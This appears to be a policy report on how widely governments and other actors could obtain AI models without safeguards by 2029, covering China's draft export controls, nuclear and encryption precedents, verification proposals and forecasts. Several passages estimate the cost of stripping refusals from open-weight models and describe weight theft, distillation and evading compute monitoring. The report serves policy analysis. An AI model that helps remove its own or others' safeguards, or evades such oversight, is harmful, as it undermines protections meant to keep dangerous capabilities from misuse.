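The draft adds 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds for models: $10^{26}$ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Access through websites and other hosted services would remain unrestricted. The American order of June did almost the reverse by cutting off hosted access.

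It isn't clear whether publishing weights would count as an export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies already have to register certain transfers in advance, such as licensing a listed technology to someone abroad, and that China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) seems to be collecting information before it decides what to license. The public comment period closed on 15 November. The ministry says the controls are narrow and that most AI technology will remain exportable.

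If meeting any one of the thresholds is enough, Kimi K3 would need a licence because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 has only 753 billion. If it uses 40 billion of them for each token, as GLM-5 does, Z.ai would have had to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the computing threshold, nearly 28 times as many as the Swiss used for Apertus. A model like GLM-5.3 would probably not need a licence unless it ranked in the top ten, but a government that wanted a strong model would look there first.

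The Chinese government may do more than the US government to reduce the supply of strong open models, because it can stop a release before the weights leave the country. US officials can only punish the developer afterwards.

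## What nuclear and encryption controls suggest for AI non-proliferation

The United States and China have so far tried to control AI models separately. People who want joint controls often point to nuclear weapons, which only nine states have after 80 years. Sceptics point to encryption software, which the United States failed to keep from foreigners in the 1990s.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

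In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 at most seven countries had them, counting Israel, which has never admitted it, and India, which had tested a device the year before. South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

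A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial effort. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that this work produces detectable emissions or needs facilities that outsiders can observe, while final assembly can happen in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore focus on the material. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes the same point about enriched uranium, and adds that enforcement has still taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

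The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, also gives states a reason to cooperate. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian plants. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Few countries can supply reactors or enrichment equipment, so after India's test the main suppliers were able to agree on common export rules.

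The inspectors have missed a lot. They largely overlooked Iraq's extensive secret programme until 1991, and the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to several states. Allison and Herzog observe that detection has usually improved in jumps after such failures. North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. AI may make the inspectors' job harder, because a general-purpose model could replace some of the experts a secret programme now has to recruit.

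The count of nine nuclear-armed countries also makes the controls look more effective than they were. In 2004, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons. Most of them never tried, often because they had a nuclear-armed ally or no enemy that justified a bomb. A forecast of how many governments *could* get an AI model without safeguards should therefore start from something like the 40, and one of how many will choose to from something closer to the nine.

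### Forty-bit keys and a printed book

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and American companies could generally sell foreigners only weakened versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has $2^{40}$ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. A 128-bit key has $2^{88}$ times as many, which is too many to try. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in about eight days, using idle time on his institute's computers.

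Officials were trying to control information, which people could copy for free. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people abroad were soon using it. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. His supporters later published the program's source code as a printed book, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Foreign companies were also writing their own encryption software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

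The encryption controls did delay ordinary customers abroad, who used whatever encryption came with their browser, but a foreign intelligence service could easily get strong encryption. Many websites still supported the weakened keys long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them. The policy probably slowed defenders more than adversaries, and withholding AI models carries the same risk in Commey's model.

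### Chips, weights and skill

AI has some components that resemble plutonium and others that resemble PGP.

| Component | Closest precedent | What they have in common | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nuclear material | Physical, expensive, made by very few companies | Ordinary businesses use them everywhere, and a given ability takes fewer of them each year |
| Published weights | Encryption software | Free to copy, impossible to recall, available from foreign suppliers | Few developers can make strong ones, and the largest need a server |
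| Research skill | Between the two | Few people have it, but ideas travel | Small experiments are invisible, and AI may take over the work |

The comparison between chips and nuclear material works well for frontier training, which needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. But physics sets a minimum for the material in a bomb, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. Over the three years to the end of 2029, it would fall by a factor of 27, so inspectors who can find a cluster of 10,000 chips today would need to find one of about 370 to keep the same ability out of reach. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey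 of ways to track and check AI chips, leaves out consumer graphics cards, which will matter more as the computation needed falls.

The main difference between AI models with published weights and encryption is that a good programmer could write encryption software from published mathematics, while few developers can afford to train a frontier model. No government can collect the copies of GLM-5.3, but the few governments with strong developers could stop them from releasing the next such model. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) writes that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are published, and doubts that traditional treaties can keep up.

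Pre-training a model is like enriching uranium, a large industrial step that outsiders can see. Removing the model's refusals is like assembling the weapon in a small laboratory. Once a developer publishes the weights, others can skip the visible step, which leaves inspectors little to look for. Closed weights are more like a guarded stock of plutonium, except that a thief takes a copy, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

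Few people have the skills for frontier AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier development. However, Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent, and knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Checking that a method works at full scale takes far more computing power, and a secret project would be easiest to notice at that stage. If AI systems learn to do most of the research themselves, the skill will be in a file that someone can copy, and controlling it will be much more like controlling encryption.

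### Guarding against rogue actors

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed a strategy that borrows from nuclear policy. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, developers would protect their weights from theft, and models would have safeguards against misuse. Deterrence would restrain the great powers, because a state that sought dominance through AI would have to expect rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres.

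This plan needs the cooperation of the countries that make the chips and those with frontier developers, but not a treaty that everyone signs. It would mainly involve checking chip sales, where the chips end up and how well developers guard their models. Its weak point is that a developer a few months behind could publish its weights. With a lag of three to seven months, a rogue actor who can't steal an American model can wait that long and download a comparable Chinese one. The plan therefore depends on China stopping the publication of dangerous models. Sabotaging data centres is no substitute, because it wouldn't remove the copies that thousands of people already have.

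China has its own reasons to agree, since criminals can use an open model against Chinese companies too. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

### A limit on training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want much stricter controls. They fear that an AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity, so they have drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building one until doing so is safe, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council and press nearly every other country to join.

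The draft would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, inspectors would track new ones from the factory, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. The table shows how the training thresholds would apply to models discussed earlier if the training began after the agreement came into force. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the draft. The first figure in the table assumes that Anthropic's chips ran at about 40% of an H100's top speed, and the rest use the rule of thumb given earlier.

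| Work | Training operations | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusals of GLM-5.3 in 2,200 chip-hours | about $3 \times 10^{21}$ | No approval needed |
| SEA-LION, 7 billion parameters | about $4 \times 10^{22}$ | Approval and monitoring |
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | about $7 \times 10^{23}$ | Approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about $4 \times 10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
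| gpt-oss-120b | about $5 \times 10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | about $6 \times 10^{24}$ | Prohibited |

These thresholds would stop Switzerland from training its larger national model, but they would let anyone strip the safeguards from a downloaded one. Sixteen H100s would do that in about six days, and they have enough memory to run GLM-5.3 afterwards. This fits the draft's purpose, which is to stop more capable models while letting people keep using existing ones. The draft would limit what a safeguard-free model can do in 2029 but would do little to limit how many governments have one.

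Which countries need to join an agreement depends on how far their AI capabilities lag behind the leader's. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years. An agreement between the two countries would therefore be much more useful than an American pause, even before anyone else signed.

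A freeze would also make the lag permanent. Countries without a frontier model could not train one, while the United States and China would keep theirs. Non-nuclear states accepted a similar inequality in 1970 and got civilian technology in return. The draft suggests access to AI infrastructure as an incentive, but after the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, other governments would want a firmer guarantee than a promise.

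Even if every country signed an agreement on AI development, one could later decide to break it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it appears difficult to make such agreements robust against this. A country that left would keep its chips and engineers, as North Korea kept its reactor. One proposed remedy is to make chips that can run models but not train them. This would hinder a state that wants to overtake the leaders in AI, but would not stop one that only wants to run a modified copy of a downloaded model.

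Gomes focuses more on that kind of user. He proposes chips that can produce proof of what they are running, limits on computation without such proof, and an international body similar to the IAEA to oversee the system. In principle, this could detect someone removing a model's refusals, which training thresholds miss. But Gomes acknowledges that the chips already in use would have to be replaced or adapted. That would take years.

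### Inspecting ideas

Limits on chips would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computing. Scher's 2026 paper therefore lists 28 measures that countries could use to verify a ban on the research itself. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for watching known organisations such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, five for checking what chips are doing, and three for keeping models, data and methods from spreading.

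Many of the proposed ways to detect forbidden AI work have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and these rewards have totaled more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward might persuade an engineer to report a secret laboratory. American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and AI companies could have them too. Software could screen a company's code for forbidden experiments and show inspectors only the suspicious parts. Not all the precedents are encouraging. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but none ever has.

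Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Such a ban would have to cover every country with capable researchers and a few chips, and more countries have those than can train a frontier model.

A short lag also limits what secrecy can achieve. Scher notes that if leading developers stopped leaking their methods, outsiders could still learn what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, a secret project with methods three months out of date needs about 1.3 times as much computing as the leader for the same result, and one seven months behind needs about 1.9 times as much. The extra computing would be a nuisance for a government but wouldn't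 stop it.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would work out a protocol to keep these models from non-state actors, according to Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to proposing joint non-proliferation. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) cites American press reports that the summit's agenda included misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, though neither government officially confirmed this.

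The Wire China article argues that open-weight models are a promising subject for a joint agreement because researchers anywhere can examine them, so neither side has to trust the other's inspectors. This is an advantage over closed models, but researchers can examine the weights only after the developer has published them, which is too late to enforce a rule against releasing a dangerous model. An agreement would have to give each side some way to test the other's models before release, which would raise the problem of trust again.

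When American officials raised worries about runaway AI with a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the worries as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The nuclear treaty offered other countries technology in exchange for restraint, but the United States is asking China for restraint while withholding chips. Narrow agreements are still possible, since the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

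A second summit, in September 2026, produced a channel for warnings about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to notify each other of incidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers, but don't expect them to negotiate comprehensive rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning system could be useful if someone stole a model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from getting one, and preventing that was Bessent's stated aim in May.

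People disagree about whether a short lag makes an agreement more likely. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that a lead that disappears so quickly isn't worth giving up safety rules for. His argument is sensible, but governments have often competed hard for short-lived advantages, and a leader who expects AI to start improving itself may think a lead of a few months could be decisive.

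### Preparing for models that will spread anyway

Many researchers think governments should put less effort into stopping the spread of advanced AI and more into adapting to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The paper recommends reducing the harm caused by a given level of diffusion.

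Helen Toner goes further in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* and wants society to instead use what she calls adaptation buffers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines these as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise expects AI security to resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention more than a traditional non-proliferation regime.

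Defenders' buffer is as long as the capability lag, which is roughly 13 to 30 weeks on the 2026 measurements. That is enough time for many rounds of browser updates, but far too little to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations, or to develop a vaccine and make enough of it. Giving selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, lets them use the whole buffer instead of waiting for a public release, but doesn't lengthen it.

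Patching software flaws works against every attacker, which is an advantage over any form of denying access to models. Once a flaw is repaired, neither a criminal with a downloaded model nor an intelligence service with a stolen one can exploit it. Non-proliferation aimed at rogue actors offers no protection from the governments that already have such models.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks will be cheap and almost impossible to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect a dangerous period when AI can attack systems not yet hardened. The October 2026 wave of vulnerabilities may have been an early example. But withholding Mythos Preview gained less than five months, so most of the protection in cybersecurity after that has to come from repairs.

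In biology, the strongest measure that supporters of resilience recommend is screening DNA orders, which is a form of denial. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Of all the measures in AI policy, this is the most similar to nuclear controls, because it restricts a physical product that most people have to buy from a specialist company. It also works regardless of which model advised the customer, or whether that model still had its safeguards. The gaps are suppliers that don't screen and machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. A government can afford such machines, so screening mainly hinders the terrorist group or lone attacker who has the model but still has to order the material.

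## The cases compared, and what they imply to the end of 2029

### Five routes side by side

For most governments, the only practical way to get a model without safeguards is to download someone else's model and modify it. The table compares this route with the other four, using figures from the cases already described.

| Route | Time after the frontier | Cost | People | Depends on | Who has used it |
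|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download and modify | About 4 to 8 months until somebody publishes, then days | Nothing for a copy others have altered; $1,200 to $4,400 to alter GLM-5.3; about $730 a day to run it | One engineer, or none | A handful of developers, the strongest of them Chinese | Hobbyists, security researchers, Chinese army researchers |
| Distil a closed model | A few months | From about $160,000 of model output, plus a base model and chips | A skilled machine-learning team | Access to the closed model | Chinese developers and universities; no known ministry |
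| Steal the weights | None, possibly before release | Up to $10 million for an ordinary operation by a leading service, far more for a top priority | About 100 to 1,000 | Nobody, until the next model | No confirmed case |
| Train at home | A year and a half or more for Apertus in reasoning | $12–18 million of computing for Apertus; $3.5 billion of state money planned in South Korea | A core team of 17 and about 70 others for Apertus | Chip makers, above all Nvidia | At least 21 government-backed projects, none known to aim at removing safeguards |
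| Obtain from a domestic developer | None | A contract | Officials and lawyers | The developer's consent, or a law that can force it | The United States |

Criminals probably belong in the top row too. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Nearly all the misuse documented before then involved closed models. But the hackers may have used a hosted version of the DeepSeek model rather than a downloaded copy.

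Developers' decisions to publish their models affected the lag in more of these cases than any other factor. DeepMind matched GPT-3 in seven months, but outsiders waited 23 months for Meta to share a comparable model. ChatBIT, the Taiwanese and Ukrainian programmes and every altered copy of GLM-5.3 also started from released weights. Computing power affected almost as many cases. It was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3, it limited Apertus, and South Korea is now planning to buy 10,000 more chips.

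Knowing that something could be done also helped followers in several cases. GPT-3 helped its rivals in this way, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, sometimes using a fraction of the computing power.

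Each of the other factors mattered in only one case. Paper archives slowed Ukraine, South Korea lost one of its strongest contestants because of a rule against foreign weights, and the Pentagon gave up a model it was already using because of a dispute over contract terms. Distillation is harder to classify, because several companies did it on a large scale but all of them were Chinese. The refusals trained into open-weight models never delayed a skilled user by more than about two weeks.

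### What forecasters have published

Forecasters have put few numbers on any of this, and most of the numbers are weak.

In 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a question on Manifold, *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, about how long open models would take to match the best closed model in 2027. He put the delay at the time at 24 months, from GPT-4 to Llama 3 405B, and noted that it had been fairly consistent since GPT-2. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 matched several of the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview, little more than four months after o1-preview's release. Because a lag that had looked stable for years shrank so quickly, every forecast that assumes today's lag will last should be treated with caution.

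In March 2026, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, gave a 74% chance that open-source AI would remain at least a year behind proprietary AI. Epoch AI's measurements were already far below a year, so either the traders were using a much stricter test or they were wrong. Writers who follow the measurements expect less change. In April, Epoch thought the gap between Chinese and American companies was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and was less sure about the longer run. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August, estimated that closed models led by about six months and that the gap would probably stay that size. Neither gave a probability.

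The most specific forecast comes from FutureSearch, a company that generates forecasts with AI. Its *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will rank first on a major index for at least a quarter of the days in 2027, and a 35–45% chance that one will do so briefly. The leading model usually holds first place for only about seven weeks, so an open model would probably have to outlast several closed releases to lead for a quarter of the year. The forecast treats GLM-5.2 as the best open model, so it predates Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's own tests put K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and ahead of Fable 5 on 12. These results make a brief lead somewhat more plausible, if one trusts a developer's own choice of tests.

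Extending a trend line has worked less well. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend on one index and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. In October the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber on Epoch's index. That is only one field, but it makes the prediction look very unlikely to have come true.

Yes-or-no questions have a different problem. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether such a model would exist on 1 January of several years. The site resolved the question as no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and annulled it for 2026. Open models trailed the frontier by some months on all three dates, so the answer depended mostly on how close a model had to be to count.

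The organisations whose forecasts would be most useful have not forecast the lag. AISI and CAISI measure it, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of spring 2026. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* forecast AI's effect on society, the arrival of human-level AI and the length of tasks AI can complete, but none of these gives a lag. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) lists the future cost of training and the computing needed for key abilities among the main uncertainties, and explicitly avoids predicting timelines.

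There are more forecasts about theft, but hardly anyone took part in them. In May 2026 traders on Manifold put the chance at 41% that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of weights by cyberattack before 2027. One automated trader there estimated 18%. A theft that the victim never noticed or never announced wouldn't count. A question on Metaculus about thefts and leaks before 2030 had six forecasters in December 2024. Manifold's question *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* stood at 50% a year later, with three traders.

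In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China steals the leading American company's best model early in 2027. The accompanying *Security Forecast* uses RAND's classes of attacker and counts a developer as secure against a class only if it would defeat an attempt by that class to steal its weights in under two months. The scenario describes one plausible course of events and does not estimate how likely it is.

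Nobody appears to have published a probability that strong open releases will end, or a forecast of how many states will be able to train near the frontier. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* comes closest to such a forecast, but it only lists countries whose from-scratch projects aim at the frontier: Japan, India, Germany and South Korea. It also calculates that Chinese weights could underlie about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027, if Qwen keeps gaining one project every three months and Alibaba keeps publishing its weights.

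### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

Training gets cheaper every year for leaders and followers alike. Followers therefore get closer to a fixed target, such as the ability to build browser exploits, but not necessarily to the frontier.

A better argument is that secrets don't last. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each one a leading company jumped ahead, and the others then worked out what it had done and closed the gap. On this view the lag should shrink until the next breakthrough. But the next breakthrough opens it again, so the lag on a particular date, such as the end of 2029, depends on how recent the last one was. Followers can also take longer than the averages suggest. On WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, open models still hadn't caught up with the o1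 generation after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

AI could also make up for some of the experts that followers lack. A small ministry team with a good programming model can do work that used to need a larger team. Epoch replies that the leading companies can run more copies of better models on their own research. It considers the gains so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expects that to change within a few years. Epoch's reply seems right, because the benefit grows with the number of chips, and the leaders have the most.

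The remaining argument for a shorter lag is state money. South Korea's $3.5 billion would once have paid for any model in the world. But American companies will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, so the Korean project may well produce a good model without shortening the lag. China could spend far more, and Epoch sees signs in the country's latest Five-Year Plan that it might, but Chinese developers are limited more by a shortage of chips than by a shortage of money.

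### Reasons to expect a longer one

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Under the formula used earlier, a tenfold gap means a follower lags by 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 15 months if it improves sixfold. Distillation is the best way for followers to shorten that lag. Epoch thinks it could cut the computing they need several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. A threefold cut would reduce the lag to between 8 and 13 months.

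That is still longer than most measurements, but the formula shows how sensitive the lag is to the chip supply. If the gap in computing grew from tenfold to thirtyfold and distillation saved no more than before, the lag would grow by 7 to 12 months. So far this hasn't happened. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch guesses that the gap in computing has also stayed about the same. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening, though a few months later his company narrowed it in cyber capabilities.

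Some evidence suggests that the lag is already growing, but this isn't established. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. It finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones, which developers can train for. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. But R1 had just closed one of SemiAnalysis' cycles, so the lag would look longer at almost any later date. Outside companies also host the open models for many of the private tests, and faulty hosting can lower the models' scores. In cyber, AISI found that the lag fell over roughly the same period.

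Hiding models' reasoning will probably matter less, because followers have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning anyway and can switch to a less protected model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users in October 2026 from altering a conversation's history, a trick that can expose a model's reasoning. Keeping the best models internal would leave followers nothing to copy, but Z.ai matched Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits even though access to that model was restricted.

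The supply of open models is the bigger worry, because China's draft export controls could reduce it. By October only four Chinese models exceeded the draft's size threshold of two trillion parameters, but ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai to exceed it too. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Within about a year, the size threshold alone could cover most of the Chinese models a foreign government would want.

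A listed model can still get a licence. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, says licences for open-sourcing AI will be automatic, with "immediate approval upon filing". Technology that is already public would be exempt. The rules were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

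China may restrict models' cyber skills more than their general ability. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and would require a licence for technology that uses AI to find software flaws. China could therefore keep approving strong general models whose developers have made them worse at hacking. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness and security. Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech.

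Developers also change their minds about releasing open weights. Meta championed them in 2024, later moved towards closed models, and then said it would eventually offer open versions of its new ones. Baidu was committed to closed models until DeepSeek's success led it to release open ones. Open releases would stop only if every strong developer held back at the same time.

### A worked estimate for the end of 2029

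This estimate consists of judgements and simple arithmetic on them. A government counts as able to get a model if, on 31 December 2029, it could have the model running without safeguards on its own machines within six months of deciding to. The estimate assumes there are 195 governments: the United States and China, about 20 with large computing resources (such as South Korea, Japan, the UAE, France and Switzerland), and 173 others.

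1. There is a 70% chance that at least one strong developer keeps publishing its weights to the end of 2029. The other 30% covers a stop in 2027 or 2028, with no return before 2030.
2. If releases continue, there is an 80% chance that the best open-weight model is no more than 12 months behind the frontier. The lags measured in 2026 leave some room for growth, but a much wider gap in computing could use it up.
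3. If such a model exists, 95% of the 20 well-equipped states and 80% of the others can run it. A model with ten trillion parameters would fill at least nine of today's eight-chip servers, which cost a few million dollars together.
4. If no such model exists, 25% of the 20 and 2% of the others can still reach the frontier of a year earlier, by training, distillation, theft or help from an ally. For the United States the chance is 98% and for China 95%, whatever happens to open releases.
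5. If releases continue, there is a 5% chance that the best model in the world on that day is open-weight. This is a cautious reading of the FutureSearch figures.
6. The chance of having a model equal to the current frontier is 90% for the United States and 25% for China. For simplicity, these two figures stay the same whatever happens to open releases. If the best model is closed, any other government needs a domestic developer or a successful theft, and the chance is 3% for each of the 20 and 0.3% for each of the 173.

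| Model without safeguards | United States | China | Each of the 20 | Each of the 173 | Average number of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any quality | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% | 97% | 190 |
| As good as the frontier a year earlier | 98% | 95% | 64% | 46% | 94 |
| – if open releases continue | 98% | 95% | 81% | 64% | 130 |
| – if they stop in 2027 | 98% | 95% | 25% | 2% | 10 |
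| Equal to the current frontier | 90% | 25% | 6% | 3% | 8 |
| – if open releases continue | 90% | 25% | 8% | 4% | 10 |
| – if they stop in 2027 | 90% | 25% | 3% | 0.3% | 2 |

On average, 94 governments could have a model as good as the previous year's frontier, but that figure combines two very different outcomes. There is a 56% chance (70% times 80%) that about 160 could have one, because they would all download the same file, and a 44% chance that only about ten could. The average of eight for the current frontier is misleading in the same way. The likely number is two or three, with a small chance that an open model leads and nearly every government has it.

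If releases stop in 2027, most governments will be left with models roughly as good as the closed models of early 2027. By the end of 2029, those models will be almost three years behind, but they would still count as models without safeguards and could build exploits at least as well as GLM-5.3.

The result depends most on the first two assumptions. If the chance that releases continue is 50% instead of 70%, the chance of wide spread falls from 56% to 40%. At 90%, it rises to 72%. If an open model has only a 50% chance of staying within a year of the frontier, the chance of wide spread falls to 35%. The hardware assumption matters less. If only 60% of the poorer states could run the model, the optimistic case for diffusion would include about 125 governments instead of 160.

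What criminals and armed groups can get depends largely on the same two assumptions. If 160 governments can download a model as good as the best models of a year earlier, so can any criminal or armed group that can rent the servers to run it. Otherwise, such models stay mostly with states that have their own developers, large computers or very good spies.

### What would test the estimate by the end of 2027

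- **The lag on private tests.** If the best open-weight model is less than eight months behind in December 2027, 80% is probably too low. If it is more than 12 months behind, the chance of wide spread should fall from 56% to about 30%.
- **Chinese releases under the final rules.** Two or more open-weight models above two trillion parameters, published after the rules take effect, would be a reason to raise the 70%. If none appears within six months, it should fall below half. Releases before that date don't count for much, because ChinaTalk points out that the draft gives developers a reason to hurry.
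- **A strong open model from outside China.** If an American, European or Korean developer publishes one within a year of the frontier, the supply no longer depends on decisions in Beijing.
- **Chinese computing power.** By ChinaTalk's count, no Chinese model had passed $10^{26}$ training operations by October 2026, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. If the largest is still well below $10^{26}$ at the end of 2027, a longer lag becomes more likely.
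- **South Korea's frontier project.** A first model within a year of the frontier would make 25% look too low for the well-equipped states. If training hasn't begun by then, 25% is probably too high.
- **An open-weight model in first place.** If one leads a major index for 91 days in 2027, the 5% in the estimate is far too low.
- **A confirmed theft of frontier weights.** This would raise the figures for every state with a strong intelligence service. Another year without one would hardly lower them, since a successful thief would keep quiet.
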